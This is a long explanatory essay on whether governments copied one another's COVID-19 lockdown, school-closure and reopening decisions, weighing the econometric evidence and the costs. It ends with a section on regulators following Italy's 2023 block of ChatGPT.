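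Erna Solberg, then prime minister, told Norwegian television in May 2020 that she had probably taken many of the lockdown decisions out of fear. Her account is more consistent with alarm shared across countries than with a wish to match Denmark. But she said this after infections in Norway had fallen to a low level, when the closures may have looked more like an overreaction than they had in March.

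### Why Sweden did not follow

Sweden borders Norway, is linked to Denmark by a bridge, and faced the same news from Italy. It still refused to copy the general closure of schools and the lockdown, keeping schools open for children under 16 and never ordering people to stay at home. But in March, in the same weeks that other countries introduced their measures, the government banned gatherings of more than 500 people and later of more than 50, and upper secondary schools and universities moved their teaching online.

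One reason Sweden did not copy Denmark's lockdown was the independence of its agencies. The Swedish constitution prevents ministers from telling an agency how to decide a particular case, and governments usually follow an agency's expert advice even when they are free to reject it. During the pandemic the advice came from the Public Health Agency, whose state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the public face of the response. Ministers under pressure to follow Denmark could cite the agency's advice.

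This arrangement helps explain why similar advice had different results. Like the Dutch OMT, the Swedish agency argued that closing schools for younger children would do little to slow the virus and would keep essential workers at home. Swedish ministers accepted that argument, while Dutch ministers overrode it in one Sunday meeting and Danish ministers went beyond their health authority's advice. But even an independent agency could choose closures, as Norway's did when it formally ordered them, so what the experts believed mattered as well as who had the power to decide.

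Legal limits made a sudden lockdown harder in Sweden, but they cannot explain why the country never imposed one later in the spring. The constitution does not provide for a state of emergency in peacetime, and existing law gave the government no clear power to confine healthy people to their homes. Parliament could change the law quickly, however. In March it took only days to give the government the power to close schools, and in April it added temporary powers, never used, to close shopping centres and other places.

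The agency's doctrine probably mattered more. Its experts expected a long epidemic, so they preferred measures that people could keep up for months and relied on voluntary cooperation as much as possible. Officials had a reason to discount other countries' decisions, because Sweden was not trying to bring infections down as quickly as possible. Ministers could also defend staying open as part of a plan, which governments without a settled one could not do. Swedish schools could keep to the plan because enough teachers and pupils continued to turn up, whereas in the Netherlands more and more had stayed away.

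Sweden's Corona Commission, which the government appointed in 2020, concluded in February 2022 that relying mainly on advice and voluntary action had been right in principle, but that the country should have taken stricter measures early in the spring of 2020. It also criticised the government for depending too heavily on the Public Health Agency. The agency's independence, which shielded Sweden from pressure to follow its neighbours, could therefore also make a mistaken judgement harder to correct.

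Tegnell thought that other governments had given in to pressure. In a Swedish radio programme in June 2020, he said it was as if the world had gone mad and forgotten everything that experts had discussed. He had attended many of those discussions, so he was well placed to notice the change. But by June Sweden had suffered far more deaths per head than Denmark, Norway or Finland, and he was defending his own decisions. His account is good evidence that a lockdown contradicted what many European experts had planned, but not that their governments abandoned those plans because of one another.

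De Vries and colleagues note that Sweden's prime minister, Stefan Löfven, who did not impose a lockdown, became more popular at the start of the pandemic, as did leaders who imposed one. Ministers elsewhere may have feared blame for acting differently from their neighbours, but in Sweden that fear would have been mistaken in the first weeks, when most governments were deciding whether to lock down.

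## Why tightening spread and loosening did not

In rich countries, reopening apparently did not spread the way closing did. Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, followed the stringency index of the OECD countries day by day from January 2020 to March 2022. They found that a country tended to tighten its measures within days of its neighbours tightening theirs, but found no discernible effect when the neighbours relaxed. If governments simply wanted to match one another, both changes should have spread in much the same way. A minister who feared blame for closing schools later than the neighbours also had some reason to fear blame for reopening them later, since parents could see children going back to class across the border.

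The studies of March 2020 could not have detected this difference. Most of them recorded when a government first adopted a measure and then dropped that government from the analysis, so they did not cover reopening.

### Measuring the pull of neighbours

Curini and colleagues used spatial econometrics, a set of statistical methods for places that may affect one another. Its basic tool is the spatial lag, the average of some variable among a country's neighbours. If a country's three neighbours score 80, 60 and 40 on the stringency index and all count equally, the spatial lag is 60. Researchers can give more weight to neighbours with closer ties. For example, *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?* weights other countries' travel rules by how many tourists each sends. If the three neighbours send 50%, 30% and 20% of the tourists, the spatial lag is 66 (0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2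 × 40).

The researchers then test whether the neighbours' average over the preceding days predicts a country's own score once they have allowed for its own epidemic. In its simplest form the model is:

own stringency = a + ρ × (neighbours' earlier stringency) + β × (own epidemic) + error

If ρ were 0.2, for example, a country whose neighbours were 10 points stricter would itself be 2 points stricter. Researchers can test for asymmetry by estimating separate values of ρ for increases and decreases. Suppose ρ is 0.2 for increases and 0 for decreases. If the neighbours tighten by 20 points and later relax by 20, the country ends up 4 points stricter than it began. After three such waves it is 12 points stricter, unless domestic factors have lowered its score.

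Failing to find a discernible effect on loosening does not show that there was none. Governments mostly tightened restrictions in a rush and relaxed them in stages, so an equally strong influence would be harder to detect in the loosening.

Curini reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in the neighbours' average stringency raised a country's score about twice as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in its own deaths per million. The comparison appears in an article for general readers published by ECAEF and another free-market institute.

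However, ministers also watched cases and hospital admissions, so deaths are a poor measure of what a government knew about its own epidemic. *Assessing the impact of local context and priorities regarding domestic disease outbreaks*, which covers 168 countries, concludes that most governments adjusted their measures mainly to domestic case numbers. But it compared case numbers with other features of the pandemic, such as the risk of importing the virus, so it does not directly contradict Curini.

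*Drivers of COVID-19 policy stringency in 175 countries and territories* found that governments also responded only weakly to their own cases. One more new case per 100,000 people was associated with a rise of 0.11 points on the 100-point index between March and August 2020, and 0.02 points over the following year. Neighbours may therefore have had a large influence, but so may anything else that affected governments in the same region at the same time.

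### Copying the nearest country

Curini's main evidence for emulation is that governments followed the nearest countries rather than the most successful ones. A government looking for a policy that worked would have studied the most successful countries, wherever they were. Copying its neighbors makes more sense for a government that wants to avoid an unflattering comparison with them.

Governments trying to learn from other countries could also give more weight to their neighbours, whose measures may be a sign that infections are about to cross the border. It was also hard to tell in 2020 which countries had succeeded, since a low death toll could result from a good policy or a late outbreak.

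A government that was learning from its neighbours should have learned from their reopenings too. If a neighbouring country opens its schools and infections keep falling, that is some of the most relevant evidence a minister could get. No response to neighbours' reopenings has been detected, and this is a stronger argument against learning than the geographic pattern of lockdowns is.

This difference is also hard to explain by the simplest kind of emulation, because a government that only wanted to resemble its neighbours would have reopened when they did. The pattern would make sense if ministers feared being blamed for deaths if they did less than other governments, but worried less about blame if they did more.

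Neighbours had more influence on countries with lower institutional quality, meaning weaker bureaucracies, less reliable data and less capable health services. Curini thinks these governments doubted they could cope if a decision of their own went wrong. But a government with poor data also has good reason to rely on what others decide, as in an information cascade, so learning explains this result about as well as emulation does.

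Curini gives the example of ski resorts in the winter of 2020–21. Switzerland reopened its resorts because it trusted that it could handle a surge in infections, while Italy kept its resorts closed because it feared that it could not. Each government acted on its own judgment of its capacity and did not need to copy another.

### Three proposed causes

Curini suggests three reasons why governments responded to foreign closures more than to foreign reopenings:

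- The emergency created groups with a stake in prolonging it. Special committees would lose their purpose when it ended, some virologists had become famous, and emergency spending had its own beneficiaries.
- Governments and voters overestimated the danger of reopening and underestimated the cost of staying closed. Many assumed, for instance, that remote lessons were an adequate substitute for school.
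- Leaders who had defended strict rules did not want to look inconsistent or incompetent by dropping them.

All three explanations are conjectures, because daily stringency scores and epidemic figures cannot show what committee members wanted or what ministers feared. These data can show whether a country responded to its neighbours, and comparing countries can show whether the response varied with their institutions.

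The first cause is unlikely to explain much of what happened in spring 2020, because new committees and newly famous scientists needed time to gain influence. The third cause can also discourage tightening, since a leader who has celebrated reopening loses face by closing again. *A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) recalls that Boris Johnson warned in September 2020 that a second British lockdown would be "disastrous" and promised to do everything in his power to prevent it.

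Phillips and colleagues also found a trend that counts against all three. Among countries that imposed compulsory stay-at-home orders or curfews more than once, most waited for far more cases each time. The Philippines imposed its first order at 19 recorded cases a day, its second at about 560 and its third at about 2,500. Wider testing probably accounts for part of the increase. But if vested interests and exaggerated fears had kept pushing policy towards tighter restrictions, governments should have become quicker to impose orders.

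The exceptions were mostly countries with very little transmission. Australia imposed successive orders when it had about 330, 60, 19 and 5 cases a day, and by early 2021 it was using orders lasting less than a week to trace and isolate single clusters.

Countries also eased restrictions substantially, whether or not their neighbours' example helped. According to *Drivers of COVID-19 policy stringency*, countries required all schools and universities to close on 61.2% of country-days (one country on one day) between March and August 2020, and on 20.8% in the same months of 2021. Limits on gatherings lasted longer, with caps of between 11 and 100 people in force on 28.3% of country-days in the first period and 31.7% in the second.

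Curini and colleagues infer that governments may have repealed some policies too late. The asymmetry between tightening and loosening is not enough to show this, because a government that ignores its neighbour's reopening and waits for its own infections to fall may be right to do so.

### Closing together and reopening apart

A more charitable explanation is that closing is more urgent than reopening. When infections double every few days, a government that waits a week to close faces a much larger outbreak, so many governments will act on the first alarming news. They can wait to reopen until conditions at home allow it. *Exit strategies from lockdowns due to COVID-19*, a review of mostly modelling research, concludes that easing is most appropriate once cases have been falling for at least two weeks.

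Suppose three neighbouring countries lock down on 16 March, and each starts to reopen exactly 14 days after its own cases peak. If their cases peak on 1 April, 20 April and 10 May, they start to reopen on 15 April, 4 May and 24 May. A researcher would find that they closed together and reopened separately, although none of them paid attention to the others.

Most countries tightened during March 2020 but relaxed at different times. Phillips and colleagues report that 90% of countries scored between 0 and 25 on the stringency index at the beginning of March, and 90% scored between 45 and 95 at the end. The middle half of countries fell within a range of 17 points in early April and 30 points by mid-June. Local epidemics cannot explain all of the variation in when countries relaxed. By June, 72 countries had never recorded an outbreak of more than 50 cases a day, so they had no real peak to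 wait for before easing.

A neighbour's reopening can even be a reason to stay closed. *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* simulated one country lifting its restrictions on 15 April 2020 while the rest of Europe kept theirs for another 4 to 12 weeks. In the simulations, an early exit by France brought a second European epidemic forward the most, by 35 days. The government of a country bordering France might have seen a French reopening both as a sign that reopening was safe and as a source of new infections. If the two considerations cancelled out, the statistics would show no effect.

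The asymmetry between tightening and loosening is therefore weaker evidence of imitation than it first seems. Shared alarm would also produce it, because frightening news reaches every government at once, while each country's outbreak subsides in its own time. Following countries until 2022 makes the results depend less on the single fortnight in March 2020, but later waves also caused shared alarm, as when the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021.

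The asymmetry is more useful against the objection that neighbouring countries can seem to imitate each other when they are responding to a shared outbreak. Shared outbreaks should make neighbours loosen together as well as tighten together. If a country's loosening had no link with its neighbours', shared outbreaks are less likely to explain the link in tightening.

Europe complicates this argument, because its countries did relax at broadly the same time. The share of European countries with a compulsory stay-at-home order or curfew fell from over 60% in April 2020 to 5% by mid-June. From July to October, such orders remained in force in over 30% of countries in Asia and Africa and around 60% in the Americas. Falling infections, hopes that the virus would spread less in summer and a European Commission campaign to reopen the EU could all have contributed to Europe's reopening. These figures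 strongly suggest that reopening had some regional pattern, but they do not show that European governments followed one another.

### Governments that watched others reopen

Officials paid attention to reopening abroad. Ireland's health information authority, HIQA, kept a running survey called *Review of international public policy responses to easing restrictions* (2020), which it updated on 9, 14 and 17 April and had expanded to 157 pages by mid-July. In one early update, HIQA deleted what it had written about Singapore relaxing its restrictions, because Singapore had reversed the change.

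Austria was among the first European countries to reopen, and Fortune (2020) called it "a much-watched example". Its chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, brought together governments that had acted early. The Local's *Austria pushes coronavirus co-operation with 'smart countries'* (2020) lists Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Denmark, the Czech Republic and Greece. Kurz chose them because they had come through the crisis better than others. Only the Czech Republic borders Austria. Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, joined a video call with the group the night before a crucial meeting with the state premiers, according to the Newcastle Herald's *PM Morrison joins club of virus champions*.

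This looks like learning from successful countries. If Australia relaxed because of what Morrison heard from Kurz, a spatial lag based on geography would miss the influence, because Austria is not Australia's neighbour. Curini found that countries did not follow the best performers, which counts against this explanation. But leaders may have learned more about how to reopen than about when, and a single stringency score captures little of how countries reopened. Phillips and colleagues found that countries relaxed in a similar order, lifting closures first and keeping contact tracing, masks and economic support for longer. Exchanging advice could have produced that order, but countries could also have chosen it independently because it was common sense.

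### How American governors eased restrictions

The American states locked down at nearly the same time, but their epidemics then diverged. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* shows that cases peaked and fell quickly in New York and Michigan but kept growing in California and Arizona. If reopening depended on local conditions, we would expect governors to have reopened at different times.

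Adolph, Amano and colleagues tested this in *The Pandemic Policy U-Turn* with the method they had used for the March closures, comparing states on the same dates. For 237 restrictions in force on 16 April 2020, covering gatherings, bars, restaurants, other businesses and leaving home, they recorded when each state first relaxed each one to allow more indoor activity. South Carolina was first, on 20 April, and by 6 July every state had relaxed at least one.

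Reopening took weeks, so governors had more time to learn from one another than they had in March. But the researchers found no evidence that states were more likely to ease restrictions once their neighbours had. States may even have been less likely to ease when the states they had usually copied did so.

Local deaths made a large difference to when states eased restrictions. A state with 5.29 deaths per million a day was 47% less likely to ease a restriction on a given day than one with 0.81. Adolph and colleagues had found that confirmed cases made only a small difference to when states imposed restrictions in March. Cases and deaths are different measures, and tests were scarce in March, but governors seem to have given more weight to their own epidemics when ending restrictions than when starting them, which supports the innocent explanation.

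Politics affected when states eased restrictions about as much as the epidemic did. Republican governors eased about nine days earlier than Democratic governors in otherwise similar states. The trend in new cases changed the date by only about two days, although it is a better guide than deaths to where an epidemic is heading. States with larger Black populations eased almost a week earlier than others, even though Black Americans were dying at twice the rate of white Americans.

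The American evidence gives little support to the asymmetry between tightening and loosening. Neighbours' closures had only a faint influence in March, so finding no influence for reopening is a small difference that could be due to chance. The same researchers also found no sign that states adopted mask mandates, another form of tightening, because their neighbours or the states they usually imitate had done so.

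They did not test whether governors followed others in their own party when reopening. But they suggest that Republican governors who resisted President Trump's push to reopen risked being "out-Trumped" by colleagues in South Dakota, Georgia and Florida. If that fear led them to reopen, loosening did spread among Republican governors.

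## Whether following others led to worse decisions

A government can copy its neighbours and still do the right thing, so evidence of copying does not by itself show that imitation made the response to COVID-19 worse. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Governments chose when to lock down or close schools partly by copying one another.
2. A date copied from another country ignores the epidemic at home.
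3. Some governments therefore acted too early, too late or without needing to act at all.

It is uncertain how much governments copied each other, because shared alarm could explain much of the evidence. Few can have copied blindly, since better-prepared countries tended to wait longer. If a government did simply follow a neighbour's timing, whether that harmed its people would depend on how far the epidemic had advanced in each country and whether a lockdown suited the country that copied it.

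### What a week's delay cost

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimate that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before governments restricted contact. Most early research had suggested five to seven days. A week's delay multiplies infections by about 2.2 if they double every six days (2^(7/6)), but by about five if they double every three (2^(7/3)). At the faster rate, two weeks' delay multiplies them by about 25.

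Governments also learned late how large their epidemics were. Pellis and colleagues found that the effect of a restriction usually took at least nine days to appear in the figures, by which time cases could have grown eightfold. A government that waited until its figures looked like Italy's would have been responding to an outbreak already several times larger than those figures showed.

A country earlier in its epidemic can therefore gain by copying one that is further along. Suppose two countries of equal size are nine days apart in their epidemics, and when the first locks down, it has 8,000 new infections a day and the second has 1,000. If the second locks down on the same day instead of nine days later, it avoids three doublings, and its wave will be about an eighth as large.

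A country that follows its neighbour into lockdown while it still has fewer infections can also reopen sooner. Dye, Cheng and colleagues (2020) found in *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* that once weekly deaths began to fall in 24 European countries, they halved about every 14 days. Suppose infections fall at that pace from 8,000 a day in the first country and 1,000 a day in the second, and both stay locked down until they have 125 a day. The first would need 12 weeks of lockdown. The second would need only six, because it acted nine days before it would have reached its neighbour's level.

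Regions within Germany and Switzerland can be compared because restrictions reached them at different stages of the epidemic. According to *Timing matters*, regions where the virus had spread less when restrictions began went on to have fewer hospital admissions and deaths, counted from the start of each region's own epidemic.

Dye and colleagues estimated that, among 30 European countries, a country with eight times as many recorded deaths at lockdown as another of the same size had about four times as many in total by the end of July 2020. Part of this link is automatic, because deaths before the lockdown count towards the total. *The sooner, the better* reports that deaths peaked at an average of 0.8 a day per million people in countries that locked down before their first death, and at 6.3 in those that locked down later. Countries that fail to record many of their deaths would also appear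 to have acted early and suffered little, so these averages probably overstate the benefit of locking down early.

Locking down early can still be a mistake when very few people are infected. A country with 20 infected people that waits a week will have about 100, which contact tracers may be able to handle. If the disease kills 1% of those infected, roughly the early rate in England, the delay would lead to less than one extra death. In a country with 20,000 infected people, the same delay would raise the number to 100,000 and lead to about 800 extra deaths.

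A country can safely wait to lock down only if it knows how few infections it has, and Britain did not know. Ferguson said in Times Higher Education's *Neil Ferguson* (2020) that the country had spent too much time testing a few hundred travellers from China and the rest of Asia when the greater risk came from Europe, and had been slow to look for infections in hospitals. Britain took its first random samples of the population on 25 April, according to *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* by Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024). A government that knows so little about its own epidemic may do better following a well-informed neighbour than trusting its own figures.

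### Britain's lost week

The British government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a lockdown on 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the government should have locked down a week earlier, which would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July. France locked down on 17 March, so if Britain had done so on the same day, its lockdown would have started only one day later than the Inquiry says it should have.

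*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, including Ferguson, 2021) models how the virus spread in each of England's seven health service regions, including their care homes and hospitals. The researchers adjusted the model to match records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then reran it with different lockdown dates. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths by 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600. The model gives a 95% probability that the lower figure lies between 15,900 and 38,400 (the 95% credible interval), so the earlier lockdown could have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. Locking down a week later would have raised estimated deaths to 132,800.

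In the model, delaying lockdown would have raised deaths by a larger percentage in regions at an earlier stage of the epidemic. Another week's delay would have raised them by 117% in London, where the epidemic began about two weeks earlier than in most of the country, and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire.

Ferguson had reached a similar figure with a simpler method. He told members of parliament in June 2020 that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut deaths by "at least a half", as Johns reported in *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs*. Prospect's *Would an earlier lockdown have halved the death toll* explains that he was extrapolating from infections that doubled every three to four days. Applied directly, that rate implies a cut of 70 to 80%. The model may have estimated a smaller reduction partly because of care homes, where Knock and colleagues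 found that outbreaks were very hard to stop once they had begun.

The Inquiry's executive summary overstated the certainty of the estimate by saying that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the national statistics watchdog, objected to that word in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary restrictions of 16 March a week earlier. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite, but stood by the finding that Britain had locked down a week late, which he said rested on all the evidence.

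Wood and colleagues make the more fundamental criticism that cases will rise until a lockdown and fall afterwards even if infections had already peaked, because governments lock down while cases and deaths are rising and both lag behind infections. They used the dates of deaths to estimate when people had caught the virus in ten European countries, counting England and Scotland separately. In most of them, infections began to fall before the lockdown. A survey that asked English people with antibodies when their symptoms had started also pointed to a peak before the lockdown.

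Knock and colleagues found that only the lockdown reliably made infections fall. But their model let the rate of transmission change direction only at 12 dates, which they chose to match government decisions. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, allowing transmission to vary more freely and changing several other assumptions. In their version, infections fell before the lockdown.

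The evidence for acting sooner is stronger than the evidence for forcing people to stay at home. If Wood and colleagues are right, a compulsory lockdown may not have been needed to reverse the first wave, though they accept that it probably made infections fall faster. But if voluntary restrictions and people's own caution stopped the growth, a week of rapid spread would still have been prevented if both had begun a week earlier. The Inquiry thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

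The estimate also stops on 1 July 2020, so it leaves out the second wave. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have made that wave larger, because fewer people would have been immune, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions. Wood and colleagues see signs of this in Portugal, Denmark and eastern Europe, which had small first waves and larger later ones. A country that copied an early lockdown still had to use the time it gained to prepare for later waves.

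### How much the measures reduced infection

In an influential study of 41 countries during the first wave, Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated that closing schools and universities reduced transmission by about 38%, limiting gatherings to ten people by 42%, and closing most non-essential businesses that served customers in person by 27%. Adding a stay-at-home order to these measures reduced transmission by only another 13%, and the effect could have been zero.

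Knock and colleagues estimate that each infected person in England initially infected 2.8 others. Based on the figures above, the first three measures would lower that number to about 0.73 (2.8 × 0.62 × 0.58 × 0.73), low enough for the epidemic to shrink. Adding a stay-at-home order would lower it to 0.64, close to Knock and colleagues' own estimate of 0.68 for the middle of the lockdown. The calculation applies average effects from many countries to England, but it supports the view that closures and limits on gatherings could have reversed the wave without a stay-at-home order.

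Some economists find much smaller effects. Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke combined studies of how strict governments were in spring 2020 and found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3%, compared with relying on recommendations. They excluded studies based on epidemic simulations, which tend to find large effects. Their estimate also leaves out the effect of precautions people took voluntarily. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data from the United States and found that visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, with legal restrictions accounting for only seven of them.

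Voluntary caution also complicates estimates of what lockdowns cost. Wood and colleagues divide a trillion pounds of extra borrowing and lost output by three million years of life, and calculate that Britain spent more than ten times as much for each year of life saved as its health service normally would on a new medicine. But much of that output would have been lost without a lockdown, because frightened people would have stayed away from shops and offices.

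The same measures worked better in some countries than in others. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) covers 40 of the countries in Brauner's data. The measures reduced infections more in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in France, Singapore and South Africa. They tended to work better in rich countries with effective governments and older populations, and worse where households were large or many people worked informally, without contracts or benefits. Each country introduced each measure only once, so the researchers had to assume that a country where one measure worked unusually well would get the same extra benefit from all the others.

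*Heterogeneity in the Effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions During the First SARS-CoV2 Wave* found that only the strictest of four levels of restriction clearly slowed the spread across the United States as a whole, and that even this level was associated with faster spread in some regions. States with the worst outbreaks may have kept strict rules longest, which would make the rules look ineffective.

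### Lockdowns in poorer countries

India announced a national lockdown on 24 March 2020, when it had 434 confirmed cases, according to Pellis and colleagues. South Africa locked down three days later with 927 cases and no recorded deaths. Italy had more than 7,000 cases when it locked down, with less than a twentieth of India's population. Pellis and colleagues thought that acting so early might have substantially raised India's and South Africa's chances of containing the virus.

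Neither India nor South Africa contained the virus. India had about 190,000 confirmed cases when it began to reopen in June, and more than 90,000 new ones a day in September. South Africa's first wave peaked in July. The conditions that Banholzer and colleagues link to weaker effects were common in both countries, where many people had jobs they could not do from home or lived in homes too crowded for distancing.

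The economic costs in poorer countries were severe. Dennis Egger and colleagues surveyed more than 30,000 people in nine low- and middle-income countries in the first months of the pandemic, and in the median survey 68% of households had lost income. Lockdowns caused only part of this loss, since trade and money sent home by migrants fell too. Lockdowns also had less potential benefit in poor countries, because COVID-19 kills mainly old people and poor countries have young populations.

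Delaying infections saved some lives. In England the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during the first wave, probably because of better treatment and less crowded hospitals. A poor country that postponed its wave until doctors knew more could have benefited in the same way if its hospitals had enough staff and oxygen.

The lockdowns in countries such as South Africa and India are the best evidence that some governments adopted a policy that did not suit them. The main fault was the general order to stay at home, which did more harm and achieved less in Johannesburg or Delhi than in Zurich. The early timing was less of a fault, because the virus was spreading undetected and an early start gave a lockdown its best chance of working.

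It is unclear, however, how much imitation was to blame. In Murray and Rutland's study of Africa, the decisions of bordering countries had no detectable effect on whether a government ordered people to stay at home, while weak preparation made an order more likely. African ministers may have locked down early because they knew their hospitals could not cope. They may also have been copying Europe or China, a possibility the study did not test.

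### What closing schools cost

Researchers Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen studied about 350,000 Dutch primary pupils who took tests before and after an eight-week school closure. They compared the pupils' progress with progress over the same months in earlier years. The pupils lost about a fifth of a school year, roughly the time that schools had been closed, so on average they learned little or nothing at home. The losses were up to 60% larger among children of less educated parents.

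Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that children lost, on average, about 35% of a school year's learning. They had not made up the loss more than two years into the pandemic, and the losses were larger in middle-income countries than in rich ones. The researchers found no good studies from low-income countries, which had some of the longest closures. Uganda closed its schools on 20 March 2020, a day before it confirmed its first case, and did not fully reopen them until January 2022.

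The effect of these closures is less certain. Brauner and colleagues' estimate of 38% covers schools and universities together. In Japan, Kentaro Fukumoto and colleagues compared similar municipalities that closed or opened their schools in spring 2020 and found no evidence that closures reduced infections. In Sweden, Jonas Vlachos and colleagues compared staff and parents at lower secondary schools, which stayed open, with those at upper secondary schools, which taught online. Teachers at the open schools were about twice as likely to catch the virus, while parents were only slightly more likely to catch it.

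School closures are therefore the critics' best example. The Dutch government closed schools just after neighbouring countries had, although its medical experts had not recommended it, and children learned measurably less for an uncertain benefit. But the learning lost in the Netherlands roughly matched the length of the closure, which suggests that closing for a few weeks would have done little harm. In March 2020, when nobody knew how much children spread the virus, a short closure was a reasonable precaution. Imitation may help explain why so many countries closed schools in the same fortnight, but not why some kept them closed for a year or more.

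### Acting together and learning less

Governments may also have gained from acting at the same time. David Holtz and colleagues combined movement data from 27 million American mobile devices with records of state stay-at-home orders and Facebook friendships. When a third of the states with the closest geographic and social ties to a given state issued stay-at-home orders, movement in that state fell as much as if it had issued its own. People made fewer trips to places under lockdown and also followed the example of friends there. A state that stayed open could undermine its neighbours' restrictions.

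*Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* simulated repeated lockdowns that countries imposed either together or at different times. Ending transmission across the continent took half as many lockdowns when countries synchronised them. When countries lock down at different times, travellers from those that have reopened carry the virus back into those that have just suppressed it.

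Countries may have gained some of this benefit by locking down at the same time in March 2020, even without an agreement. But the simulated gain depended on countries also reopening and locking down again together, and imitation did not lead them to do that. Europe never ended transmission, so the result remains untested in practice.

Acting together also made it harder to learn which measures worked. If twenty countries close schools and offices on the same day and infections then fall, either measure could have been responsible. Brauner and colleagues could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because most countries closed both at nearly the same time. Banholzer and colleagues had the same difficulty with measures introduced in quick succession or on a single day.

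Comparing countries with similar policies can also make those policies look useless when they are not. *How much does government's short-term response matter for explaining cross-country variation* (2024), a study of 84 countries, found that the strictness and speed of government measures accounted for only about 9% of the differences in recorded infections. But if every country had adopted the same measures at the same stage of its epidemic, the measures would have accounted for none of the differences, however many infections they prevented.

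The few governments that acted differently were therefore valuable to everyone else. Wood and colleagues note that Sweden provided the first wave's only test of what models predicted would happen without a lockdown. Modellers at Imperial College London had forecast about 35,000 deaths there if the whole population kept its distance but did not lock down, but fewer than 6,000 people died. The forecast was far too high, though a lockdown might still have saved lives.

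Deliberately varying policy in March would have been dangerous, since each week of waiting multiplied infections by five. The risk was much lower once infections had fallen. In May and June 2020, researchers in Oslo randomly chose which of about 3,800 gym members could return to their gyms. They found a single infection, in someone who had not yet used the gym. If governments had reopened schools and shops first in a few randomly chosen towns, they could have learned within weeks how reopening affected infections, which researchers still dispute.

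### Good outcomes and good reasons

Whether a government decided well depends on what it knew at the time. A government that copied its neighbours and suppressed the virus may only have been lucky, and governments that sensibly follow one another can all settle on the wrong policy in an information cascade. Ferguson told members of parliament in June 2020 that what scientists knew in March about the virus's spread and deadliness had justified the lockdown. Later evidence that voluntary restrictions might have been enough does not make that judgement unreasonable.

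A government that is unsure whether it needs a lockdown can have good reason to follow a neighbour into one. Suppose it could find out within a week. If it locks down now and the lockdown proves unnecessary, it has wasted one week. If it waits and the lockdown proves necessary, infections will have grown fivefold, and bringing them back down at the pace of decline that Dye and colleagues measured would take nearly five extra weeks of lockdown. To minimise its expected time in lockdown, the government should act now if the chance that it needs one is above about 18% (1 / (1 + 4.7)). A neighbour's decision could reasonably raise its estimate of that chance from 10% to 20%, if it thinks the neighbour knows something it does not.

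This reasoning works only if the government will lift the lockdown once it learns that the lockdown was unnecessary. If it found out after one week but kept the lockdown for three, the threshold would rise to about 39% (3 / (3 + 4.7)). A government that locked down only to avoid standing out is the most likely to keep an unnecessary lockdown in place.

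## How governments have followed one another on AI so far

Governments have had several chances since 2023 to follow one another on artificial intelligence (AI). Some arose from an AI warning sign, which is an incident, test result or expert alarm that comes before AI systems have caused severe harm at scale and suggests that they could. Others arose from a privacy breach or the sudden popularity of a foreign app. There are too few cases to calculate a useful hazard ratio, so the evidence consists mostly of dates and what officials wrote at the time. It suggests that concern about AI spreads quickly between governments, but that measures have spread quickly only when governments gave up little by adopting them.

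### Blocking a chatbot

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, cited the breach on 31 March when it announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking Italians from using ChatGPT.

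Other regulators reacted within two weeks. The French and Irish authorities asked the Garante about its reasons, and Germany's federal commissioner said a German block was possible in principle. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 4 April, and Spain's authority did so on 13 April. That same day the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities meet, set up a task force on ChatGPT. Although these authorities took up Italy's concern, none of them blocked the chatbot.

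A common shock explains this less well than it explains most of the later cases. Every regulator could have read about the breach in March, yet the European ones acted only after Italy had, and some contacted the Garante directly. Still, alarm about AI was rising everywhere at the time. OpenAI had released a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March, and a widely reported open letter had called for a six-month pause in developing such systems. Canada's commissioner said he was acting on a complaint.

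The other regulators also had little to gain from a block of their own. OpenAI returned to Italy on 28 April after adding an age check and a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data for training. Regulators in Paris and Madrid got the form without blocking anything. The block also disrupted some Italians' work, at least briefly. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of software to get around such blocks.

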